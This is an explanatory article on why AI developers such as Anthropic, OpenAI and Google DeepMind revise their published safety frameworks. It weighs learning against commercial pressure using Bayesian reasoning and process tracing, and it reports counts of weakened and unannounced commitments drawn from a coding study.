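# Inferring why AI developers change their safety policies

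## What are AI developers' safety frameworks, and how have they been revised?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will judge whether one of its most capable models is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do if so. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These policies address severe risks, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over the work of AI research. Twelve developers have published a framework since 2023, and seven of them have since issued at least one new version. Comparing versions shows what changed, but it is harder to establish why, because a company could make the same edit after learning that a rule served safety badly or after finding the rule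 too burdensome to keep while rivals moved ahead.

### What a framework contains

The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared all twelve documents. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine recurring elements, four of which matter most here. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. Evaluations test whether a model has that ability, before release and often during training. Required safeguards for a model past the threshold include security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) and limits on what users can get it to do. The consequence is what the developer must do if the safeguards are not ready. The strongest consequence is a pause commitment, a promise to stop or delay training or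 release.

In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. All twelve had a provision on updating the policy, so a revision alone is not a sign of bad faith.

The parts fit together as an "if-then" commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, gives a clear case. One of its thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the safeguards attached to it bore the label ASL-3, for the third of Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels". Written out in plain words, the rule ran:

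*If* a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such a weapon and use it, *then* Anthropic will not release the model until it has put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and completed a follow-up assessment.

Under a companion rule, if a model still in training proved at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause the training until that security was ready. If the company could not put the safeguards in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The strictness of the commitment depended as much on this fallback as on the threshold, and an edit to either could loosen the rule.

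OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. The second rule became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company has placed at the Critical level.

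### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. Anthropic later said it had intended its framework as an example that other companies could draw on when writing their own. OpenAI published a "beta" version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024.

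That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that each would publish a framework for severe risks. Four more joined later. Naver and Magic published their frameworks in the summer of 2024, and seven others (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA) followed between 3 and 17 February 2025, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty signatories. According to an edition of METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that predates NVIDIA's document, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

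The twelve safety frameworks differ in focus and method. NVIDIA's and Cohere's focus on risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophic risks, while xAI's and Magic's have relied on numerical test scores far more than the others.

### The revisions up to December 2026

The fullest record of the changes is *Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and traced individual commitments from one version to the next. He counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength does not count. The table draws on his corpus and the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), and omits first versions.

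| Developer | Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 Oct 2024 | 2.0 | Turns the general promise to pause into a promise to reduce interim risk promptly; doubles the interval between evaluations to six months |
| Anthropic | 31 Mar 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| Anthropic | 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
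| Anthropic | 24 Feb 2026 | 3.0 | Rewrites the policy; drops unilateral pause commitments; adds safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| Anthropic | 2 Apr 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that the company remains free to pause |
| Anthropic | 29 Apr 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| Anthropic | 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
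| Anthropic | 8 Jul 2026 | 3.4 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research |
| OpenAI | 15 Apr 2025 | 2 | Reduces capability levels to High and Critical; moves persuasion risks elsewhere; adds a competitor clause |
| Google DeepMind | 4 Feb 2025 | 2.0 | First revision, which the company explained in a blog post |
| Google DeepMind | 22 Sep 2025 | 3.0 | Lets risk relative to competitors inform release decisions; removes a numerical example from the AI research threshold |
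| Google DeepMind | 17 Apr 2026 | 3.1 | Adds or strengthens more commitments than it weakens |
| Meta | 7 Apr 2026 | 2 | Changes the rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"; adds many commitments |
| Microsoft | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | Changes the review of the framework from every six months to at least every twelve |
| xAI | 20 Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | First version not marked as a draft; weakens a promise of outside testing of safeguards |
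| xAI | 30 Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | Takes a new title; makes few material changes |
| xAI | 30 Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 | Replaces a numerical limit on model dishonesty with a qualitative criterion |

A competitor clause, which appears in the OpenAI row, lets a developer adjust its safeguards in response to what rivals do. The table includes large and small revisions, and both tightening and loosening, though loosening is more common. Zhu traced changes to existing commitments and found that about three-quarters weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

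The form of the documents has also changed. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists recommendations for the whole industry first, followed by the company's roadmap and its risk reports. One appendix now contains notes on the safety levels that organised the earlier versions, and another covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic has largely abandoned the type of policy that used if-then rules like the one quoted above.

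Anthropic's latest confirmed framework is version 3.4. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. No finished replacement was known by early December. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the table relies on Zhu's corpus, whose newest document dates from July 2026, so it would not include any autumn revisions by these four companies.

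Anthropic later made two safety changes outside its framework. On 19 October it removed a goal on internal testing from its safety roadmap, having met the goal early according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next models, and had postponed the start of that training from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If that account is right, Anthropic tightened its practice without a reported change to its framework. Because a developer's framework and its conduct can change separately, inferring its motives from only one of them will miss relevant evidence.

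### What the law requires of a revision

Until recently, a developer could change its framework without disclosing it. Two sets of rules now apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to Zhu, a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days. The statute does not define "material modification".

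Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Each update must include a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, and companies must give the update to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models, within five business days.

Neither regime requires a list of every changed commitment. A developer can write that it has made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive", give a reason, and leave readers to find the dozen clauses it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

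Some developers now keep two safety documents. Anthropic has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025. In it, the company promises to publish changelogs with justifications within thirty days, closely following the wording of California's law. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Anyone who follows only a developer's better-known policy can miss commitments in the other document. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, considers its compliance framework the weaker of its two documents and objects that it has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models.

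### Rationale, driver and motive

Both regimes ask for the developer's publicly stated reasons for changing a framework. Those reasons may differ from what caused the change and from what the people who approved it had in mind.

Anthropic's first safety policy called for evaluations every three months. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, the company disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

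A driver is anything that helped cause the revision, whether or not anyone considered it a reason. The missed deadline was probably one. A crowded release calendar could have been another, even if nobody mentioned it in a meeting.

A motive is a reason a decision-maker acted on, and it belongs first to an individual. Suppose an engineer favoured six months between tests because the tests would improve, and an executive favoured it because fewer tests would delay fewer launches. Both would have approved the same sentence, so readers could not distinguish their motives from the published text, even though the stated rationale would be sincere for only one of them and merely convenient for the other.

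A claim about a company's motive is really a claim about the people with authority over its policy. "Anthropic wanted better tests", for example, might mean that most of those people had this reason for changing the policy, or that the decision would have gone the other way without it. If they disagreed, the company may not have had a single motive.

Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 of its policy cited what the company had learned in two years, whereas Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* sets his remark beside the official wording. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, had not worked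 there when it made the original commitments, so a company's apparent change of mind can partly reflect a change in who makes the decisions.

People often argue about a company's motives by listing its actions. In October 2026, Calvin listed actions that he thought counted against Anthropic, including version 3.0 of its safety framework. Amodei responded with his own list, which included a delayed model and support for SB 53. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each item. A defender could likewise suggest a good motive for each item on Calvin's list, which is why such exchanges rarely change anyone's mind.

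It helps to have the candidate drivers in view before weighing any evidence. Five recur.

Under the learning explanation, a developer changes a rule because new evidence or experience showed that it served safety badly. Anthropic's 2024 review includes details that could support this explanation. Besides the late tests, the company admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one domain it could not make the confident predictions its policy assumed.

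Commercial pressure means that the old rule would have reduced the company's revenue, slowed it down or weakened its position against rivals. Kaplan's remark suggests this explanation. A competitor clause is less direct evidence, because it shows that the drafters considered rivals but not that rivalry caused the rest of the revision.

Political factors include both the general attitude of governments and direct pressure from them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* links version 3.0 to a political climate that favours competitiveness and to the lack of federal agreement on AI rules. It also reports that, on the day of the release, the US defense secretary gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. But that dispute concerned a different policy, and the shared date is weak evidence that the two events were linked.

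A developer may simplify its framework so that staff can apply it. OpenAI gave this reason in 2025 when it "streamlined" its capability levels to two. The reason is plausible, but it is also easy to give, since almost any deletion makes a text simpler.

Legal alignment means rewriting a voluntary policy to fit a new statute or code. xAI released a version of its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests legal alignment, but xAI published no explanation that could confirm it. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it had adjusted its framework's "update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The new interval, at least once every twelve months, matches the minimum in the EU Code. But reviews every six months would also have met that minimum, so the law can explain why Microsoft reconsidered the clause but not why it chose the longer interval.

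## Why is learning hard to tell apart from commercial pressure?

A safety framework requires little of a developer whose models are weak. Suppose a company promises strong security for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Until a model comes close to that threshold, the promise delays nothing. The company also learns nothing from it, because nobody has had to decide what counts as help or find out whether engineers can meet the security standard. When a model does come close, testers discover which evaluations work and which clauses are too vague to apply. At the same time, managers discover how much engineering time the rule would take and how much revenue it would delay.

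New evidence about a safety rule and a new reason to escape it tend to arrive together, and either could lead a company to loosen the rule. An outsider who sees only the revision cannot separate the effects of these two causes, a problem known as confounding. A late change fits both explanations, so the timing that critics often point to does not show which is right. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, shortly before it first had to meet that standard. OpenAI announced its rewrite as Astra neared the Critical threshold. In each case, the company had more evidence to learn from than a year earlier, but it also had more to lose commercially.

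Learning should show that some rules were too lax and others too strict, whereas commercial pressure pushes almost entirely towards loosening. Most changes to existing commitments weakened them, which is some evidence for pressure. The evidence would be stronger if honest learning could be expected to loosen and tighten rules equally often, but Zhu notes that no theory predicts this. The people who wrote the first frameworks knew little about the risks and may have erred on the strict side. A company also notices an over-strict rule quickly, because it gets in the way of work, while a lax one can go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

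*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that changelogs that give reasons for changes would help outsiders distinguish adaptation from weakening. They would help, but a company responding to commercial pressure can also publish reasons.

### What "the dominant driver" means

Even someone with full access to the company might have no simple way to say whether learning or commercial pressure caused a change. Anthropic's experience of late and hurried tests, for example, may have been enough to cause its move to six-monthly evaluations, with commercial pressure present but making no difference, or the reverse. Each may also have been enough without the other, which philosophers call overdetermination. Or both may have been needed, if the poor tests led the company to reconsider its schedule and a crowded release calendar then led it to make the change.

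What separates these cases is what would have happened if one driver had been absent.

| Case | Without the learning | Without the pressure | Dominant driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone sufficed | No edit | Same edit | Learning |
| Pressure alone sufficed | Same edit | No edit | Pressure |
| Either would have sufficed | Same edit | Same edit | None |
| It took both | No edit | No edit | None |

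A driver is dominant if the edit would not have happened without it but would still have happened without the other. In the last two rows neither driver is dominant, so the edit has no single "real reason", though people who argue about the real reason usually assume there is one. If either driver would have been enough, a defender who says the company would have made the edit for safety alone and a critic who says it would have made it for money alone are both telling the truth.

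The answer also depends on how narrowly one describes the edit. Without commercial pressure, Anthropic might still have lengthened its evaluation interval, but only to four months. Learning would then explain why the interval grew, and pressure would explain part of how much it grew. It makes more sense to ask about one clause and one size of change than about a whole revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same main driver.

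### How pressure works through sincere belief

Commercial pressure can influence what developers learn from evidence, as well as what they decide. This can happen through motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence more favorably when it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. Someone who reasons this way is not lying and may not realize they are doing it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for this tendency in 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases to which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. That difference is modest, and although the auditors' own valuations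 leaned the same way, the difference between the groups' valuations was not statistically significant. But the client was imaginary and nobody had to justify an answer to it, so the study may understate the effect of a real client.

This experiment could not show whether the auditors believed what they wrote. A further experiment, with 112 paid volunteers, came closer to testing that. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, who all studied the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if their figure was close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million, so agents who knew their advice was slanted had a financial reason to drop the slant. Yet the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers'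 agents at $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had shifted their valuations, the sellers' agents said about $0.9 million and the buyers' agents about $0.1 million, which together account for roughly an eighth of the gap.

Agents on a flat fee were biased too, so working for one side seems to have been enough to bias them. A safety researcher who owns no shares in an AI developer could therefore still come to read the evidence in the company's favour. Moore and colleagues found no significant effect of pay on the private valuations, so the experiment does not support the common assumption that larger financial stakes make sincere judgement worse.

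People can also arrive at a convenient belief by neglecting the facts against it. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a road accident and assigned each to one side of a $100,000 lawsuit. Before negotiating, the students predicted what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. The plaintiffs' predictions exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average, but by only $4,676 when the students had first listed the weaknesses in their own case. All the students had the damaging facts, but they seem to have given those facts proper weight only when they had to write them down. In earlier work by the same researchers, warning people about the bias had no effect.

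The size of such effects is less certain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated an earlier experiment by the same group, in which some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case and others learned it afterwards. Those who knew their side first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis found that there was probably no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the difference in settlements.

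Commercial pressure could influence which evidence an AI developer looks for. A company might ask its staff to find out whether a burdensome clause in its safety policy is unworkable, but never ask whether a clause that is easy to meet is too weak. Everything in the resulting report could be true, and the company would have learned something real by investigating a question that commercial pressure led it to ask.

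A change in who decides can have the same result without changing anyone's mind. If leaders promote people who already think the old rule is too strict, or if its defenders leave, everyone who approves the revision may have sincerely held that view for years. Evidence from outside the industry suggests that people differ in how far they want to guard against their own bias. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) ran experiments with 9,323 advisers, who recommended one of two products to a client and earned a small commission on one of them. Advisers could choose whether to see evidence about a product's quality or learn which product earned them a commission first. When this choice carried a cost, 30% would pay to see the evidence first, and 41% would pay to learn about the commission first.

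Among advisers who preferred to see the commission first, those who did see it first were more likely to recommend the product that paid it than those who did not. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that experts might sort themselves into organisations according to how strictly each one guards against bias, though they did not test this. A change of personnel also doesn't show that commercial pressure determined who was selected. For example, we can't tell from Holden Karnofsky's late arrival at Anthropic why the company hired him or why his case for version 3.0 won.

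An honest rationale does not rule out commercial pressure. A member of Anthropic's staff could sincerely believe that two years of experience had discredited unilateral pauses, yet might not have drawn that conclusion from the same experience if rivals had been further behind. In the terms of the table above, the conclusion would have required both learning and pressure, because the evidence was ambiguous enough to allow it and the pressure made it attractive. Pressure may even distort judgment before anyone proposes a revision, since, as Karnofsky has remarked, there can be pressure to declare dangerous capabilities absent.

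The rationale may still be true, since a rule can be both expensive and bad, and people with an interest in dropping it may be right about its faults. Outsiders can be biased too. Working for a campaign group that exists to find fault with AI companies can presumably bias a critic, just as working for a client can bias an auditor.

### Weighing the evidence

Since one clue rarely settles the matter, an outsider needs some way to combine several. Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability for updating a belief on new evidence, has a convenient form for comparing two explanations:

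posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable it is that learning drove the revision than that pressure did, before seeing the clue. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if learning drove the revision, divided by the probability of seeing it if pressure did. Even a clue that fits the learning explanation perfectly doesn't favor it over pressure if it fits both equally well.

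In this example with invented numbers, a reader initially considers learning and commercial pressure equally probable. The company then publishes an announcement that cites lessons learned. A company that had learned something would almost certainly say so (probability 0.95), but a company under pressure would probably say it too (0.85). The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.12, which raises the probability of learning from 50% to 53%.

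Next the reader compares the old and new texts and finds that the company loosened the clause its next model was about to trigger and didn't mention the change. Suppose the chance of finding this is 0.1 under learning and 0.4 under pressure. The chance is lower under learning because a company that had discovered a fault in the clause would have had good reason to explain it. Multiplying the previous odds of 1.12 by the ratio of these chances, 0.25, gives odds of about 0.28 to 1, so the probability of learning falls to about 22%.

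| | Reader who starts at 1 to 1 | Reader who starts at 3 to 1 for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% | 75% |
| After the announcement | 53% | 77% |
| After the unannounced loosening | 22% | 46% |

The reader who began with more trust in the company ends up close to even odds, while the other now thinks commercial pressure is far more probable. They reach these different conclusions even though they agree on every fact and on the strength of every clue. Much of the public argument about AI companies may likewise be disagreement about a company's character that only appears to be about the clause.

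The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1. Unannounced changes are common. On Zhu's strict count, developers' own accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. That count treats a change as unidentified if the account mentioned the general class of commitment but not what happened to it. Because omissions are so common, an omission alone is weak evidence. The low figure is defensible only because it covers something rarer, an unmentioned loosening of the clause that was about to bind. A reader who thinks changelog writers overlook many clauses might put the figure at 0.3 instead. For someone who started at even odds, that raises the probability of learning from 22% to 46%.

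The example also assumes that either learning or pressure caused the edit, but not both. Legal alignment or simplification could have caused it instead, or learning and pressure could have worked together. Suppose three explanations have equal prior probability: learning alone, pressure alone, and a mixed case that required both. If the first two keep their earlier figures, and the mixed case gives the announcement a probability of 0.95 and the unmentioned loosening 0.3, the results are about 13% for learning alone, 47% for pressure alone and 40% for the mixed case. The probability that pressure was necessary is then 87%, and the probability that learning was necessary is 53%. A reader who had considered only the first two explanations would have concluded that learning probably played no part.

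Finally, multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent given each explanation. Suppose the reader adds a third clue, that the company also left the loosened clause out of its blog post, and again uses 0.1 and 0.4. The probability of learning drops below 7%. But whoever left the clause out of the changelog would very probably have left it out of the blog post too, whatever the reason for the edit, so the new clue adds almost nothing. Long lists of a company's good or bad deeds can mislead in the same way when several items reflect the same decision.

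### Four tests from process tracing

Few people would want to estimate the probability of an unmentioned edit. Political scientists, who often have to explain a single event from scattered documents, use a rougher method called process tracing. They examine evidence about how the event unfolded and ask which explanations it supports. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) describes four tests, adapted from work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether failing rules out an explanation and whether passing confirms it.

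| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly weakens its rivals | Slightly weakens the explanation |
| Hoop | Keeps it in contention and somewhat weakens its rivals | Eliminates it |
| Smoking gun | Confirms it and substantially weakens its rivals | Somewhat weakens it |
| Doubly decisive | Confirms it and eliminates its rivals | Eliminates it |

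Google DeepMind's 2025 revision could reflect either learning or commercial pressure. The company's threshold for AI research had referred to a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates", although Zhu records that the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". A threshold without a number is easier to interpret generously, which suggests pressure. But the staff may have learned that the number was less precise than it looked, because nobody could measure a doubling of research progress.

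If learning explains an edit, the company must have had the relevant evidence before it decided. This is a hoop test, meaning that an explanation that fails it is ruled out. Anthropic's explanation for its longer evaluation interval passes, because the late round of tests came before version 2.0. If the first rushed tests had come afterwards, they could not have caused the change. Commercial pressure could still explain the change, but it has to pass its own hoop test, which is that the decision-makers expected the old rule to hurt the business. xAI has published no account of its revisions, so outsiders cannot check whether it learned anything first, and the missing records should not be counted as evidence that it didn't.

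Jared Kaplan's comment to *Time* about competitors "blazing ahead" is close to a smoking gun for the claim that rivals mattered, because an executive would be unlikely to volunteer this if it were untrue. But it doesn't show that the motive was commercial, since a person can oppose a unilateral pause for safety reasons if it would hand the lead to less careful companies. A leaked message asking colleagues to soften a clause so that a launch could keep its date would be a smoking gun for commercial pressure. If no such message comes to light, that weakens the commercial explanation only slightly, because companies rarely publish their internal messages.

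A doubly decisive test would need evidence like this hypothetical record. In spring, a committee rejects an edit to a safety policy as unsafe. In summer, the same committee approves the edit without any new safety evidence, and its minutes list a rival's launch as the only reason. Of the two explanations, only commercial pressure would account for the reversal. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, evidence this strong is rarely available in practice.

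The tests simplify likelihood ratios. A hoop test looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the explanation were true, and a smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Collier warns against treating the four categories rigidly, because a clue's category can depend on what the investigator already knows. A clause loosened a week before a launch is a straw in the wind, or weak evidence, to someone who knows only the dates, but it is nearly a smoking gun for commercial pressure to someone who also knows that the launch would have broken the old clause and that no new test results had come in. In a 2019 addendum, Collier cites work by Sherry Zaks and adds that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. A smoking gun for pressure therefore rules out learning only if the investigator has separate grounds for thinking that the two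 did not act together.

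## Which clauses changed, and did the developer say so?

Before outsiders can weigh a loosening that a developer didn't mention, they have to find it by comparing the old and new versions of the framework clause by clause, then reading whatever the developer published about the revision. Social scientists call this method coding. A reader sorts passages into categories under written rules, so that someone else can repeat the work and check the result. Zhu's preprint from September 2026 applies the method to 710 commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers.

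### How to code a revision

The first step is to collect every version, which can be difficult because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only fixed typos or links, but by late March 2025 Meta had posted a copy of its framework that no longer covered models that match but don't exceed the most capable ones. The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the descriptions against the texts.

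Next the coder splits each version into commitments. A sentence counts as a commitment if the company is its subject and it either uses a verb of commitment, from "must" down to "may", or describes a standing practice in the present tense. For example, "We will test each model before release" would count, but a sentence about how dangerous biological weapons are would not.

The coder then looks for each commitment's successor, the passage in the new version that governs the same thing, even if it has been renumbered or reworded. Some commitments move to a companion document, so Zhu searches companion documents before recording a commitment as removed. The coder labels each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or, if it has no predecessor, added. When a commitment becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu records it as weakened and flags it as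 mixed.

A change counts as material only if it affects at least one of six dimensions. The examples in the table come from Zhu's corpus, except the one on disclosure, which Anthropic described in its notes on version 3.4.

| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What does the commitment cover? | Meta stopped covering models that only match the most capable ones |
| Threshold or trigger | What sets it off? | Anthropic dropped a rule that a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) calls for full testing |
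| Actor | Who must act or check? | xAI replaced a promise that outsiders would test its safeguards |
| Strength | How firmly does it bind? | Google DeepMind changed "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" for its written safety arguments |
| Disclosure | Who learns what? | Anthropic now shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, where it used to share them with all staff who hold regular clearance |
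| Consequence | What follows from a result? | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" |

Whether deleting an item from a list is a material change can depend on the words that introduce the list. If a developer promises to test for several dangers "including" cyberattacks and later deletes cyberattacks, Zhu treats the deletion as material because the developer had guaranteed to cover every item it named. If the list began with "for example", the rule would stand without the deleted item.

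The last step is to read the revision account, the developer's own statement of what changed, such as a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up text. The coder asks whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta gave both the old and new rules for high-risk models in its changelog, so Zhu codes the change as announced. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, without mentioning that the reviews would become rarer, so Zhu codes that change as partially announced. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The second version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the difference in any of the twelve items in its changelog, so the change is silent.

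### The pause clause in Anthropic's policy

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. This is a commitment about the consequence of a result. The company called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its framework in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies.

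Zhu matches it to a passage in version 2.0 about what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately. Anthropic wrote that it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve stopgaps that were faster or simpler to implement than the required safeguards but gave "the same level of assurance".

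The old clause required Anthropic to stop or delay, but the new one required it only to reduce the risk, which it might do without stopping. The new passage is also narrower, because it concerns only ASL-3 while the old clause covered every safety level. Comparing only the verbs would miss these changes, since "commit to" and "will" are equally binding. Zhu codes the commitment as weakened.

Zhu then checked the revision account, found no mention of the change, and coded it as "silent". Anthropic's 2024 announcement, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, described a "more flexible and nuanced approach" while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Under Zhu's rules, a sentence that general doesn't count as announcing a change, because readers couldn't use it to find the clause. It could also mislead them, since anyone who read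 only the announcement would probably conclude that the pause was intact.

Anthropic could object to this on two grounds. First, if a stopgap gives the same assurance as the required safeguards, the public is no less safe than it would be under a pause. Second, part of the pause remained. By version 2.2 at the latest, the policy included the companion rule on pausing training until ASL-3 security was ready. A coder who matched the 2023 clause to that rule would record the pause as narrowed rather than replaced.

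Both matches are coded "weakened", because the original covered release as well as training and applied at every level. They differ in how much the commitment weakened, but the coding doesn't measure size or combine related changes. For example, a commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post about version 2.0, noticed that executives who decided to release a model had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but found no such requirement for the stopgaps. If the commenter was right, Anthropic had both loosened the consequence and left its overseers out of the most important decision.

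### How many changes developers announced

Zhu defines a silent revision rate, the share of material changes that a developer's own account does not identify. It has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of what changed in its four revisions, so only the other eight of the twelve can be checked. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which Zhu codes 140 as announced, 134 as partially announced and 118 as silent. In a partially announced change, the developer mentioned a group of commitments but did not say which had changed, or in which direction. The share of unannounced changes is 64% if these are included (the strict rate) and 30% if they are not (the lenient rate).

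Developers that wrote more about a revision did not reliably disclose more of its changes. Anthropic wrote about 14,000 words on version 3.0 and explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but 58 of the revision's 86 material changes count as silent on the strict reading, and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention doing so. In 2024, cyber operations was the only entry on that list.

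A redline, a marked-up copy of the text, makes such losses easier to find. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, whereas the changelog and version history did not identify two of them on the strict reading. Even with the redline, readers had to work out for themselves whether two of the five changes made the rule tighter or looser. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

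### Which way the commitments moved

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out.

Two of Zhu's choices raise the share of weakenings. Zhu counts mixed changes as weakenings; without them, the share is 70%. Zhu also excludes 173 new commitments, which have no earlier version to compare with. If they counted as tightening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That figure probably understates the weakening, because a new reporting duty hardly makes up for a lost commitment to pause. But the frameworks did gain many new commitments while most changes to existing ones weakened them.

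It is harder to tell whether developers were also less open about loosening their policies. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full breakdown, calculated from Zhu's counts, shows where the gap comes from.

| How the developer's account treated the change | Weakenings (187) | Strengthenings (54) |
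|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30% | 48% |
| Partially announced | 37% | 22% |
| Silent | 33% | 30% |

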